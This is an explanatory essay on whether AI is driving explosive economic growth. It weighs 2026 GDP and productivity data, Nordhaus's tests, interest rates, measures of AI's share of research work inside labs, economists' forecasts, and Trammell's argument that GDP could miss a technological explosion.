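American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is what that growth would come to if it continued for a full year. The quarter's rate was well above the average of 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, but only roughly equal to the average from 1951 to 1973, which *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts at 4.06%.

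Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. It was also below the bureau's figures for 1947 to 1973, about 2.8% a year, and for 2000 to 2007, about 2.7%.

The two figures can diverge because GDP includes a data centre as soon as someone builds it, even if its chips never make anyone more productive. Axios attributes the upward revision to GDP partly to business investment in AI. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by the other $4 billion that year. If the company builds an identical one the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but construction adds nothing to growth. For construction alone to add a percentage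 point to American growth every year, domestic spending on it would have to rise by roughly $300 billion a year.

Data centres bring lasting gains when people use them to produce more. The clearest sign would be faster total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. This growth averaged about 1% a year in the five years to 2025. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that computers added about 0.65 percentage points a year in the late 1990s.

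### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus designed the tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to detect an approaching growth explosion before it showed up in GDP. In his model, growth takes off only if computing can easily replace other inputs. In that case, as computing gets cheaper, firms buy so much more of it that its share of their costs rises towards 100%, and the whole economy eventually grows as fast as computing does.

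One of the seven tests concerns consumers, who should spend a rising share of their budgets on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus found no such shift. The other six concern production:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found in data to about 2014 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Its price was falling slowly, except for computers |
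| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take many decades |
| Computers and software come to dominate the capital stock | Their share was rising, but would take about a century |

Capital's share of income has probably continued to rise. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as capital income. A rising capital share fits the test, but a singularity in Nordhaus's model would take the workers' share close to zero.

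A fall in labor's share of income also means that total pay is growing more slowly than total income, so the wage test gives little sign of explosive growth. Productivity gives little sign of it either, because it is growing more slowly than it did at its earlier peaks.

The growth of capital is the hardest test to pass. If American capital is about 3.5 times GDP, as in Korinek and colleagues' model, an extra $1 trillion of chips and buildings in a year would increase the capital stock by less than 1%. Net investment would have to exceed GDP for the stock to grow by 30% a year. Explosive growth would therefore require machines that produce far more per dollar than today's capital does. AI spending could change the mix of capital much sooner, so the share of computers and software is the test most likely to change first.

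These tests work best if an explosion builds gradually. In models with weak links, automating the last few tasks brings the largest gains, so most signs could look ordinary until shortly before growth took off. The 2026 figures are good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but much weaker evidence about growth in the 2030s.

### What interest rates would do

Interest rates might give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Companies that expect very profitable machines also want to borrow. Both push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard equation in growth theory is:

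real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth in consumption per person

ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2025. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about −1% in 2021 and mostly between 1.5% and 2.5% from mid-2023 through 2025. This large increase came as central banks were raising rates to fight inflation, and the same kind of bond had yielded more than 4% in 2000. Bond investors as a group were evidently not confident that explosive growth would arrive within a few years.

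The rates do not rule out that investors saw some chance of much faster growth. With γ at 1, certainty that consumption would grow by 2% a year for nine years and by 30% in the tenth would raise the ten-year yield by about 2.4 percentage points. A one in ten chance of the 30% year would raise it by only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. A serious fear that AI would kill everyone should also raise rates, since people would have less reason to save. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors did not confidently expect either outcome, but investors could be wrong.

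### What AI does inside the laboratories

AI research has changed much faster than the economy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers a computer can check.

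Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when success is easy to check. This is a reason to doubt that the time horizon measures progress towards automating all of research.

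Company records come closer to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

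In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such records undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the benchmark trend implies tasks more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who may be new to a problem, and an expert in that area could be up to ten times as fast.

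Naam is right about the level, but the OpenAI figures do not clearly show slow progress. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points in both March and October. The 23-point gain on the shorter tasks therefore equals roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, close to METR's pace. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their ability to complete short ones reliably. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could distort either calculation.

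Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, based on Slack messages and other internal records, so it is better evidence of a rapid change than of the exact share.

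### How much faster research has become

From August to October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's work overall. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave little weight to informal votes in which employees put their own speedup as high as 12-fold.

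METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

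The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that computing power did not start growing faster. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A company can speed up by catching up, so a twofold speedup at Anthropic doesn't mean that AI as a whole is progressing twice as fast.

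OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. The frontier models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agents' activity has grown much more. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that their working time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI had warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress slower than such measures of activity suggest.

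A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives another rough estimate. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Suppose research input is labour^θ × computing^(1−θ), as in the earlier discussion of experiments. If the two sacrifices are equally costly, then:

0.6^θ = 0.7^(1−θ)

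This gives a θ of about 0.41. Losing 40% of the people would reduce research input by about 19%, so the agents must raise it by about 23%. This estimate relies on opinions, and the formula may be wrong, but 23% is much closer to the 17% on the index than to the 11-fold rise in agents' working time. With this θ, the software feedback loop would accelerate without more chips only if returns to research, r, were above about 2.4.

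### Why GDP can stay ordinary

Even a large speedup in AI research would have little immediate effect on GDP. National accountants mostly value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If a laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same budget, measured output doesn't change until better products reach customers.

AI products also start as a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 0.5% of GDP and doubles its output every year, while everything else grows by 2%, adds half a percentage point to growth in the first year. If its prices keep up with other prices, it makes up almost 13% of GDP after five years, and the economy grows by more than 14% the following year. If its price instead halves every year, its share stays near 0.5% and it adds only half a point every year. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with both paths. The industry's share of spending would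 distinguish the two sooner than total GDP would.

Slow adoption and the need for physical work delay the effect further. Fast progress on software is therefore evidence that one condition for explosive growth is closer to being met, but it provides little evidence about the others.

### What economists and forecasters expected

Karger and colleagues asked people how much these obstacles would matter. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast American growth first overall, then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030.

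In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but respondents could assume that laws or slow adoption would limit its use.

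Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of average annual growth.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
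| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the overall and rapid ones. Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The groups gave wide ranges around their medians. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range was 1% to 7%, and the typical AI expert's was 2.3% to 9.3%. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%.

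Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's abilities may therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

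The forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth models, which usually produce explosive growth once firms can use machines for nearly all work as cheaply as people. Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect ordinary growth in 2029, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, almost 20 years after the AI in the rapid scenario arrives. The economists may have expected lasting legal or physical limits, or they may have relied on past growth rates without working out what the scenario implied.

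Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, though reweighting the economists to match everyone invited made little difference. The survey's timing is a more serious limitation, because it closed in February 2026, before most of the year's advances. AI has already passed the slow scenario's threshold for software on METR's tasks, but not on real research tasks at OpenAI, where agents complete only about a third of those that take four to eight hours.

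### Whether GDP would show an explosion

All of these forecasts treat GDP growth as the measure of success. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could explode without GDP growth doing so. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption, the largest part of GDP, roughly as follows:

growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

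Suppose people buy only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Once people spend half their money on music, measured growth is only 3%. As food becomes so plentiful that more of it hardly matters, people spend a larger share of their money on music, and growth falls towards 1%. The economy appears to be doing worse even though everyone has as much food as before, and music as well.

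People change what they buy as they get richer, which is a deeper problem for GDP than the familiar complaint that it leaves out the value of new or free products. Statisticians could in principle correct that omission by asking people what those products are worth to them. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available at the time could not have helped him as much as a single new good.

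Trammell also constructs an economy in which the output of every good grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at its own date. Measured growth still stays constant forever, because by the time a good becomes free, people have shifted all their spending to newer, scarcer goods. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, for example, are already practically unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain steady frontier growth since the demographic transition, when growth began to come less from extra people and more from new kinds of goods.

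The constant rate depends on the functions Trammell chose, and he notes that some new goods, such as semiconductors, grow faster than old ones. His argument shows only that GDP growth could stay ordinary during a technological explosion. He thinks that robots able to do everything, including building more robots, could raise growth a million-fold or more. He bases this on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he sees about a one in three chance that a fixed resource, such as beaches or human attention, permanently limits GDP first. Overall, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate at about one half. Ten times the present world rate is roughly 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

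His argument concerns an economy in which robots and their products are multiplying rapidly, so it does not explain the ordinary growth of 2026, when even very large spending on AI adds less than 1% a year to American capital. But if GDP were still growing by 4% a year in 2045, that alone would not show whether AI had failed to restore the old feedback or had restored it and filled the economy with new goods.

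Testing for acceleration would then require other measures. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how fast people are consuming physical resources. To measure living standards, he and Jones propose combining interest rates with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk values their life at $10 million by this measure. As life gets better, people should pay more to keep it. Interest rates alone would be a less reliable warning, because new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable even to people who had become very rich.
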